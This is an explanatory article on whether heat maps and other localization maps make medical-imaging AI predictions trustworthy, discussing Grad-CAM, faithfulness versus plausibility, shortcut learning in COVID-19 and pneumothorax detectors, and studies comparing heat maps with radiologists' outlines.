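# Does a plausible localization make an AI prediction more trustworthy to clinicians?

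## Localization maps and what they are meant to tell a clinician

Software that analyses medical images returns a prediction, usually the name of a disease with a probability. Many systems add a localization map, which is any mark on the image (a colour overlay, a box, an outline) that the software presents as the region its prediction is based on. Clinicians see these maps on X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and brain scans. Developers supply them because the models are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out the reasons for a diagnosis by looking directly at those numbers.

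*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presents a network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and gives the probability of pneumonia, together with a heat map, a colour overlay showing how much each region influenced the prediction. In one example, from a patient with pneumonia in more than one lobe, the network correctly predicts pneumonia and the heat map highlights areas over the right upper and left lower lobes. The radiologist who wrote the caption took the highlighted areas to mean that the network had detected airspace disease (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) in those lobes and had based its diagnosis on it.

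The caption contains a claim about place, that the network relied on those two lobes, and a claim about content, that it relied on diseased lung. A heat map can be good evidence about place for a physician, depending on how the software produced it, but it is much weaker evidence about content.

### Heat maps and detector boxes

CheXNet was trained only to predict disease labels, with no information about where pneumonia appears in an X-ray. Its data came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image has up to 14 disease labels, which a program extracted from the written radiology reports. After training, a separate calculation on the classifier produces a heat map for each image.

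A bounding box, unlike a heat map, usually comes from a detection model trained to reproduce rectangles that experts drew around suspected findings on many images. For a new image, the model outputs the coordinates of a box. *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology* describes a similar choice in chest radiography between computing a saliency map (another name for a heat map) from a classifier and building a model that learns to segment (outline) regions of the image while it classifies.

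A detector's box is a separate prediction from the classifier's. Suppose a hospital runs CheXNet alongside a detector. CheXNet predicts pneumonia, and the detector draws a box around an opacity in the right upper lobe. The two predictions may well agree for good reasons, but the box gives the physician no information about what CheXNet computed. It would be in the same place if CheXNet had been responding to a letter in the corner of the film.

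Readers can easily confuse a map of where the disease is with a map of what the model used. *COVID-19 Infection Map Generation and Detection from Chest X-Ray Images* (2020) trained segmentation networks to outline COVID-19 infection, then trained the encoders of those networks (the part that extracts image features) as plain classifiers and computed heat maps from them. The outlines located the infection far better than the heat maps, which marked places outside the lungs. The paper dismisses these marks as highly irrelevant, and they were irrelevant to locating the infection. But a classifier may have used something outside the lungs to make its prediction. If so, the marks would have been useful evidence of that, and an outline from the segmentation network would have hidden it. The comparison cannot settle whether the classifier did this.

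A detector needs explaining as much as a classifier does. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and their colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration trained a standard detector to find lesions on synthetic mammograms, then computed heat maps to explain its output.

One advantage of boxes is that a physician can look inside them. *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* argues that clinical users need not follow every step of a network if they can verify its output by eye, as with a segmentation, but that a diagnosis or prognosis demands more. Checking by eye does seem enough to establish whether an opacity is present. It doesn't settle whether the opacity is pneumonia, because, as the essay *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* points out, a patchy white area in the lungs can have many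 other causes.

### How Grad-CAM turns a score into a patch

The best-known recipe for a heat map is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed to work on a wide range of image networks without retraining. These networks are convolutional: layer after layer, they pass small learned filters over the image. The last such layer puts out a stack of feature maps, each a small grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern turned up at each place. Write $A^k$ for the k-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ for its cell in row i and column j, and $y^c$ for the network's raw score for a class c, here pneumonia. Then

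$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The calculation starts with the gradient, which is the rate at which the pneumonia score would change if one cell became slightly more active. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map gives a single weight, $\alpha_k^c$, for how much that pattern counts towards pneumonia in this image. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell. ReLU then sets every negative sum to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the places that raise the score. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question. The software stretches the resulting coarse grid to the size of the image and colours it from cold to warm.

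The grid measured 14 by 14 cells in the two networks that the Grad-CAM paper gives as examples. On an X-ray that shows a field 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide. The patch has a smooth outline because the map was stretched, not because it follows the anatomy. Removing the negative values hides whatever counted against pneumonia. Draelos and Carin (2020) note in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that software normally rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. A patch can therefore be as red for a prediction of 30 per cent as for one of 95 per cent.

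The patch shows where the network responded but not which pattern it responded to, because the map is a sum over feature maps. Many patterns may have contributed at one cell (the edge of a rib, a texture, a tube), and the map keeps only their total. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limit for a photograph of a cat, where the map located the animal but didn't make clear why the network had predicted "tiger cat". The gap matters more on an X-ray. Another of the CheXNet examples shows a patient with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on the right side and a chest tube, the drain used to treat it. According to the caption, the network detected the abnormal lung, but colour over that side of the chest would fit a network that had detected the tube just as well. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists pneumothorax models that relied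 on chest drains among the known failures.

Averaging the gradients can also put the colour in the wrong place. For example, a single feature map might have two cells, one over the lung with activation 1 and gradient 0.8, and one over the heart with activation 3 and gradient 0. In a network that ends in one layer of weights, the heart cell adds nothing to the score. But Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, 0.4, which gives 0.4 for the lung and 1.2 for the heart. Draelos and Carin propose an alternative, HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient before summing across feature maps. This gives 0.8 for the lung and 0 for the heart. They prove that for networks of this kind the map matches the calculation of the score.

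The error also appears on chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marks the lungs, while Grad-CAM, run on the same model and scan, marks the body wall and the heart. A physician who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have distrusted a model that had used the right organ. This error does not occur in networks that average each feature map before the final layer, such as the widely used DenseNets and ResNets, because there both methods give the same map. CheXNet is a DenseNet, and its patches come from an older method, CAM, which also gives this map. So this error does not affect the patch over the right upper lobe, and the physician can conclude that the region raised the score.

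Occlusion is a more direct method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the probability of the correct class fell at each position. The map shows where the probability fell most, and making it requires running the network once for every position.

Methods define influence differently, and their maps can disagree. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* shows 15 maps of one pneumonia X-ray, made with variants of two related techniques. Several concentrate on the visible opacity in the lower lung, while others give substantial weight to normal anatomy and background. Whether a map highlights a plausible area therefore depends partly on which method the vendor chose, and a vendor who chooses by eye will tend to pick a method whose maps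 look plausible. A box on the screen may also come from a heat map rather than a detector. Selvaraju and colleagues made boxes by keeping the parts of each heat map above 15 per cent of its maximum and framing the largest remaining piece.

### Plausible, faithful, clinically true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, writing about models that process text, separated two qualities that researchers often run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Medicine needs one more, explanation correctness, meaning how far the content of the explanation is clinically true, whatever the model computed. (Usage varies: when Draelos and Carin write "explanation correctness" they mean faithfulness.)

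Researchers can test whether the patch over the right upper lobe is plausible by showing it to physicians and asking them. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) had neurosurgeons rate how closely the highlighted areas on brain scans matched their clinical judgment. Many studies instead measure how much the map overlaps with an expert's outline. The answer also depends on who is asked, since what convinces a domain expert may not convince a layperson, as Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) remark in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*.

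Testing faithfulness requires a proof or an experiment on the model, such as deleting the highlighted region and seeing whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in this test, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Testing explanation correctness requires evidence about the patient, such as a CT scan that shows whether the right upper lobe is diseased.

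A faithful map can look implausible. Lago and colleagues imagine a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlights this information would be faithful, but any radiologist would call it implausible. The map would still be working as intended, because explanation methods explain the model and not the world, as CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* stresses.

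An explanation can also help users without being faithful, as in a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg. A system classifies text and highlights words as its explanation. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon put more trust in answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The same method would work on X-rays if the system marked a random spot in the lungs when it was right and a spot in the black margin when it was wrong. The marks would still help, even though all of them would be unfaithful and most would be clinically false, since a random spot in the lungs is seldom the diseased one.

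Any correlation between the plausibility of a model's explanations and its accuracy will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations are faithful. This is a weaker form of the point Jacovi and Goldberg make with a scenario they admit is extreme, in which a system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. One may object that such a system could simply correct the wrong ones, but the weaker form doesn't require that ability. An experiment in which clinicians do better with heat maps is therefore no evidence that the heat maps are faithful.

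In real maps, the split between faithfulness and persuasiveness is milder, but the less faithful map can still be the more convincing one. Draelos and Carin had 42 crowd workers compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of a photograph and an object in it, on a network for which HiResCAM is provably faithful and Grad-CAM is not. In 18 of the 20 object classes, the workers more often picked the Grad-CAM map as better focused on the object. These were laypeople looking at objects such as dogs and sofas, so the finding may not carry over to radiologists.

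### Persuading and checking

Developers and hospitals want maps both to make clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice and to help them reject it when it is bad, and these aims can conflict.

Many researchers in the field hope that explanations will help clinicians accept AI. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, write that a standard argument for explanations is that they will build trust among health workers. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that current methods can support decisions about individual patients, and recommend rigorous validation of the model as a more direct way to achieve the same goals. The paper on *HybridCATNet*, a pneumonia model, offers a typical reassurance. It reports that clinicians rated the model's heat maps 4.6 out of 5 on average for coherence, and presents this as a sign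 that the maps are fit for clinical assessment.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* says a physician could use a localization map to check whether the model focuses on the areas physicians use or on irrelevant spots. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* goes further, saying that saliency maps are better suited to exposing a wrong focus than to explanation.

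The two purposes can be distinguished in data only by separating the cases in which the AI is right from those in which it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice. The invented numbers below assume 100 yes-or-no cases, with the AI right in 80. Because each case has only two possible answers, a clinician who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer.

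| Condition | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 60 | 10 | 25% | 50% | 70 |
| Map that persuades | 72 | 16 | 10% | 80% | 76 |
| Map that supports checking | 70 | 4 | 12.5% | 20% | 86 |

Persuasion raises the number of correct cases here from 70 to 76 because the AI is right more often than the unaided clinician. A study that reported only accuracy would make the map look successful, even though clinicians now accept 16 of the AI's 20 errors. A clinician who accepts every prediction gets 80 cases right, the same as the AI alone, so the two together can exceed 80 only if the map helps clinicians reject errors.

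Clinicians who check predictions against their localization maps can end up rejecting a correct prediction because its map looks odd. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) describes an X-ray on which a network correctly found both pneumonia and a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The colour for pneumonia lay on the areas of concern, but the colour for the effusion was not where one would expect it. A physician who rejected every prediction with a misplaced map would have rejected the correct effusion finding. That finding may still not have been justified, meaning reached on grounds that support it.

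A plausible map can persuade a clinician to accept a wrong prediction. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) calls such a map a misleading explanation and argues that selecting explanation methods for plausibility will produce more of them. The practice is common. Of 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a criterion.

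Clinicians can use maps to check predictions only if plausible maps accompany correct predictions and implausible maps accompany errors. The *TrustNet* paper, on a stroke detection model for CT, reports this pattern, but in only six images. The colour falls on the damaged tissue when the model is right and elsewhere when it is wrong. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the ratings cannot show whether maps for its errors would have looked less plausible.

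## A COVID-19 detector that was right for the wrong reasons

In the first year of the pandemic, several research groups published neural networks that reportedly detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of model and concluded that most of its performance came from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not evidence of the disease. Accuracy did not reveal the problem because the models often gave the right answer.

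These models are historical, and DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone there used it on patients. The case still matters because developers had assembled training data the same way for CT scans and for other diseases.

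### How the data sets were joined

COVID-19 X-rays were scarce in 2020, so developers took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same in their first data set. The positive images were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which an online collection had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from ChestX-ray14, which was used to train CheXNet and contains X-rays from a single American hospital. A network could therefore classify every training image correctly from any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering on the film.

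The team trained a DenseNet, the same type of network as CheXNet. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research groups had released directions for building their published detectors instead of the trained models, and that the same directions can produce different networks because of chance variation in training. The team therefore built and audited hundreds of variants.

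They scored the networks by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The networks did well on new images from the same two collections but lost half of their predictive performance on a second data set, from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. "Half" presumably refers to the margin above chance, since halving the AUC itself would leave a model no better than guessing.

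Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on test images from that data set and badly on images from the other one. The Spanish data had seemed safer for training because one research team had published both the positive and the negative images, and both came from the same region. But the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods, so the networks could still learn shortcuts.

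DeGrave and colleagues tested two benign explanations for the drop in performance at other hospitals. One was that complex networks may be more prone to shortcuts than simple ones, but simpler models showed the same drop. The other was that the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the X-ray shows nothing, whereas X-rays chosen for publication probably show clear disease. But performance still dropped when the team relabelled the Spanish images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

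### What the heat maps and generated images showed

To find the shortcuts, the team first computed heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray with many reference X-rays, here from uninfected patients, and adds up how the model's output responds to each pixel as the reference gradually changes into the image. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers (letters or metal tokens that show left or right), the diaphragm or the edges of the image, which suggested that the networks might be using these features. On one COVID-19 X-ray the strongest colour was in the bottom corners, and on another only the diaphragm was highlighted.

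The team then trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed laterality markers and altered the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, so the generators had changed most of what the classifiers relied on. Because the generators changed the lungs and the markers at the same time, this test can't show how much the classifiers relied on each.

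Editing single features by hand gave clearer evidence. In one pair of X-rays, the team swapped the laterality markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, which divides them by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. The reported p-values imply that only four patches had a larger effect than the marker in the uninfected patient's image, and none did in the infected patient's. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the prediction, by 6.57.

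DeGrave and colleagues inferred that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at other hospitals, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work in both data sets. The networks used one such shortcut, the patient's position. Networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, but this doesn't show that the COVID-19 detectors used those shortcuts, only that they were available. "A minority" is therefore an estimate, though a reasonable one. The team also concluded that a good score at another hospital cannot rule out shortcuts.

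### Pneumonia models that identified the hospital

Two years earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had reported a similar problem with less extreme data. The team reproduced CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Both sources included patients with and without pneumonia, but 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2 per cent at NIH. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

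The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, because identifying the hospital doesn't help rank patients who all attend the same one. At a third site, in Indiana, it scored 0.815, although that figure is based on only 39 pneumonia cases and has a confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on one hospital alone scored slightly lower in Indiana (0.725 and 0.756), so pooling the data had not obviously made the model worse, though it had made the combined score of 0.931 misleading.

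Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for over 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. To test whether pneumonia models use this information, they drew samples of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, a network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, a network scored 0.899 on the two hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. Since nothing else changed, this is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

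Much of the information that identifies a hospital would be invisible on a heat map. Laterality markers strongly influenced the network, but it could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Differences in scanning or image compression can leave traces across the whole film, including the lungs. A pneumonia model that used those traces could highlight a patch over the lungs, and a physician would have no reason to object.

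The risk remains even when a model is used in only one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, against 32.8 per cent in the emergency department).

### Correct predictions and justified predictions

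A prediction can be correct without being justified, and vice versa. In the invented examples below, a prediction counts as justified if the model based it on medical evidence in the image, as a radiologist would.

| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A patient has COVID-19, and the model predicts it from hazy opacities in both lungs. | A patient has COVID-19, and the model predicts it from a marker style common in its positive training images. |
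| **Wrong** | A patient has influenza with similar opacities, and the model predicts COVID-19 from them. | A patient has healthy lungs, and the model predicts COVID-19 from the marker style. |

Accuracy depends only on the row, so a detector whose correct predictions all rest on the marker can score as well as one that uses the lungs, until it receives images with different markers. A prediction based on good grounds can also be wrong, as with the influenza patient, where a careful radiologist might make the same mistake.

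When the shortcut is a marker in a corner of the film, a heat map should help a physician tell whether the model relied on it or on signs of disease. The heat map is much less useful when the shortcut lies next to the disease.

### A shortcut in the right place

A chest drain in a patient with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) shows that somebody has already diagnosed the condition. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined Zech's reproduction of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

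| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain (20% of cases) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The positive predictive value is the share of positive predictions that are right. The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with published results, but it did not show the weak performance on patients without a drain. These patients most need the diagnosis, because a pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

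*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that performance fell on two public collections of chest X-rays when the test left out images with drains. Neither comparison proves that the models relied on the drain, because cases without one may also be harder to see. A more direct test would be to digitally remove the drain and check whether the prediction changed, like the marker swap for COVID-19. Reliance on the drain is still the most natural explanation, because drains are easy to see and often accompany the label.

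Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test heat maps. But if a model had responded only to the chest tube, a coarse map would probably colour the correct side of the chest, as in the CheXNet example of a patient with a chest tube. The map would be faithful and plausible, even though the model had relied on the wrong feature. A sharper map might separate the tube from the edge of the collapsed lung, but a physician would read it that way only if they suspected the tube.

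### Can heat maps expose a shortcut that nobody suspects?

DeGrave and colleagues already suspected shortcuts when they computed their maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They deliberately built flawed models, including one that estimated bone age group from hand X-rays. For that model, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and included knee X-rays and photographs of dogs in their tests.

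The researchers counted a model as flawed only if adding the shortcut to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85 per cent of them into the class linked to that shortcut. They counted a model as sound only if the figure was below 10 per cent for every shortcut. They therefore knew which models relied on a shortcut and could compare the two groups' heat maps.

Heat maps could confirm that the model relied on the tag when an investigator knew about it and chose images that contained it. They were less effective at revealing reliance on the blurred background, which has no distinctive shape. On images without the shortcut, the maps of flawed and sound models did not differ in a way that reliably revealed the flaw. This is because a model cannot respond to an absent tag, so its map has to highlight something else, which may well be the bones. The heat maps also produced false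 alarms, in which sound models appeared to depend on the artificial features.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Some saw only predictions, and others also saw a heat map, an explanation based on named concepts (such as stripes) or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. No type of explanation helped the unwarned group detect the flawed models. Among people who were warned, only the concept-based explanation helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Classifying dog photographs is very different from radiology, but a later experiment also tested hospital clinicians with deliberately biased models.

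*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It also offers a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. But even if flawed models produce measurably different maps from sound ones, a physician sees only the maps from the model the hospital bought and has no sound model's maps to compare them with.

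The success of DeGrave and colleagues is compatible with these results. Laterality markers appear on many X-rays, lie outside the lungs and are easy to recognise. The team also checked its suspicions by editing images. Janizek told the Allen School that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with the problems becoming clear only over many. A clinician who reads one map for one patient is much less able to find a shortcut than a researcher who compares hundreds.

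### Shortcuts in more recent work

Researchers still consider shortcuts a problem. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, published in August 2026, adds an example from mammography, where models trained on images from one manufacturer's equipment picked up characteristics of that equipment and did worse on other machines. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) attributes many failures in medical imaging to shortcuts such as site-specific artefacts. Both are judgements about the field, and neither estimates how many current products rely on shortcuts.

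Developers can compare a model's performance between men and women because hospitals record sex. But ChestX-ray14 has no label for chest drains, so a radiologist had to notice the pattern and add one. *Beyond Metadata*, a recent paper, makes the general point that important failures do not always match the categories developers have recorded.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically by sorting the pneumothorax images according to the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 84 per cent of the images in the group with few errors and 17 per cent of those in the group with many. The same method did not separate the important groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason the method can fail. Training pushes networks to ignore image variations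 that do not matter for the label, so a technical variation that causes errors may leave little trace in the features used for sorting.

### Is a proven record enough?

Philosophers and doctors disagree about what justifies relying on a medical prediction. London (2019), Durán and Jongsma (2021) and McCoy and colleagues hold that a proven record of accuracy is enough. Medicine offers some support for this, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes a related position, proposing that qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify systems on that basis instead of trying to explain them afterwards.

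Others hold that clinicians need a medical reason for the prediction in each case. The 2026 review compares an unexplained AI prediction to a pathology report that gives only "malignant" and 94 per cent confidence, which would be too little for many serious decisions. DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use.

For the COVID-19 detector, a test at the hospital where it will be used is better protection than a heat map. Its excellent score, achieved on bad grounds, may seem to show that clinicians need to see a model's reasons. But the score came from images in the same two collections that supplied the training data, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital. Performance drops when the model moves to a hospital with different markers on its images, and a local test would reveal this without a heat map. A physician who relied on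 heat maps would reject some predictions because the colour lay on a marker, but would accept others because it lay on the lungs.

A local record can also go out of date. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 model that scored an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer. A hospital that relies on a local record therefore has to keep updating it.

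The pneumothorax model is a harder case for those who would judge a model by its record. Hospitals everywhere treat the condition with drains, so a model that relies on them could keep its overall score at a new hospital with a similar mix of patients. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models of this kind may generalize well and still have little clinical use. If a hospital moved the model to its emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, it might miss the cases it was meant to find.

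Defenders can reply that the emergency department needs a record of how the model performs on patients without drains. That is right, but someone has to know that drains matter before testing those patients separately, and that knowledge came from a radiologist thinking about what the model might be using. Choosing the right record therefore depends partly on medical reasoning about what the model bases its predictions on, even if the physician at the bedside never sees an explanation.

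This model's localization map would probably satisfy people who want grounds for each individual prediction, even though they need an explanation that distinguishes a tube from the edge of a collapsed lung.

The basis for an individual prediction does matter when a clinician combines that prediction with other information. DeGrave describes a system that infers from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and raises the probability of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. The association may hold at every hospital, and the system may have a good record. But the physician already knows the patient's age and may count it twice by treating the prediction as independent evidence from the lungs.

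These two models suggest that a model's performance on similar patients is a better safeguard than a localization map. An emergency physician deciding how much to trust the pneumothorax model should give more weight to its AUC of 0.77 for patients without a drain than to a map that highlights the correct side of the chest.

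## Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

A network can detect a finding reliably even when its heat map marks the wrong part of the X-ray. In October 2022, Harvard Medical School announced a study of this problem led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. The team compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark for the heat maps.

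### Two ways to score a heat map

The networks were trained on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with labels for whole images. The test set held 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines of the findings, and three others drew the outlines for the human benchmark. The ten findings did not include pneumonia because it is a clinical rather than a radiological diagnosis.

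A heat map fades out gradually, so the team chose a cut-off for each finding and treated everything above it as the map's outline. Their main measure was intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two outlines share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. For a heat-map region H and a radiologist's outline R,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|}.$$

Suppose a radiologist outlines an opacity of 10 square centimetres and the heat map marks 30, of which 8 lie inside the outline. Together they cover 10 + 30 − 8 = 32 square centimetres, so the IoU is 8/32, or 0.25. A tighter map that marks 10 square centimetres and shares 4 with the outline also scores 0.25 (4/16). The IoU therefore doesn't distinguish a map that covers most of the opacity and a lot of healthy lung from one that misses more than half of the opacity.

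The other measure, hit rate, is the share of maps whose hottest pixel lies inside the reference outline. It does not take area into account. For this comparison, the benchmark radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding.

The benchmark radiologists knew which findings were present, but the networks had to predict them. To keep the comparison fair, the team calculated the main heat map scores only from findings that the network had correctly detected.

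### How far the maps fell short

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet generally did better than the other combinations of method and network, so the team compared that pair with the radiologists.

| Finding | Grad-CAM's IoU compared with the radiologists' | Grad-CAM's hit rate compared with the radiologists' |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten findings | 24.0% lower | 29.4% lower |
| Lung lesion | 76.2% lower | 65.9% lower |
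| Consolidation | 128.1% higher | Not significantly higher |

Harvard Medical School's summary that heat maps consistently underperformed is true of the averages but not of every finding. Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU for five findings and a significantly higher one for two, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). Its hit rate was significantly lower for seven findings and significantly higher for none.

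Disagreement among radiologists about where consolidation ends probably explains much of the result for that finding. An IoU can't exceed 1, so if Grad-CAM scored 128 per cent higher than the radiologists, they must have scored below 0.44. Their best score on any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. An IoU of 0.5 may therefore be good for one finding and poor for another, and it is hard to interpret without a human score for the same finding.

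The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM localized them poorly, with an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9. In almost two thirds of cases, the heat map's hottest point lay outside any device, although the network had correctly reported one.

One possible reason is that the radiologists were instructed to outline implanted and invasive devices but ignore the wires and stickers of heart monitors. Patients with tubes often have monitor wires too. If the network had learned to respond to the wires, a heat map that accurately showed this would have counted as a miss. The study did not test whether it had.

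### Small findings and confident predictions

Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Its fitted overlap with the radiologists' outlines, measured as IoU, rose by 0.566 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding. It fell by 0.425 from the least to the most elongated examples, and by 0.256 as shapes filled less of the rectangle around them. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists also varied with these features, so small findings did not affect both equally.

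The team suspects that Grad-CAM's coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells reduces its overlap with the radiologists' outlines. If a nodule fills one cell and the heat map's patch covers the three-by-three block around it, the IoU is only 0.11, even if the patch is perfectly centred. The grid can also cause misses, because the hottest point of the stretched map lies at the centre of a cell and a small nodule may lie between two centres.

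On a three-dimensional scan, unlike a single X-ray, a heat map can highlight the wrong slice as well as the wrong spot within a slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist who did not know which method had produced each map judged that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the slice containing the lesion and that none highlighted the lesion's core.

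The published chest X-ray scores may also be higher than the maps a hospital would see could achieve, because Saporta's team averaged the heat maps of several trained versions of each network. Maps from the best single version had a lower IoU than the averaged maps for all ten findings and a lower hit rate for six.

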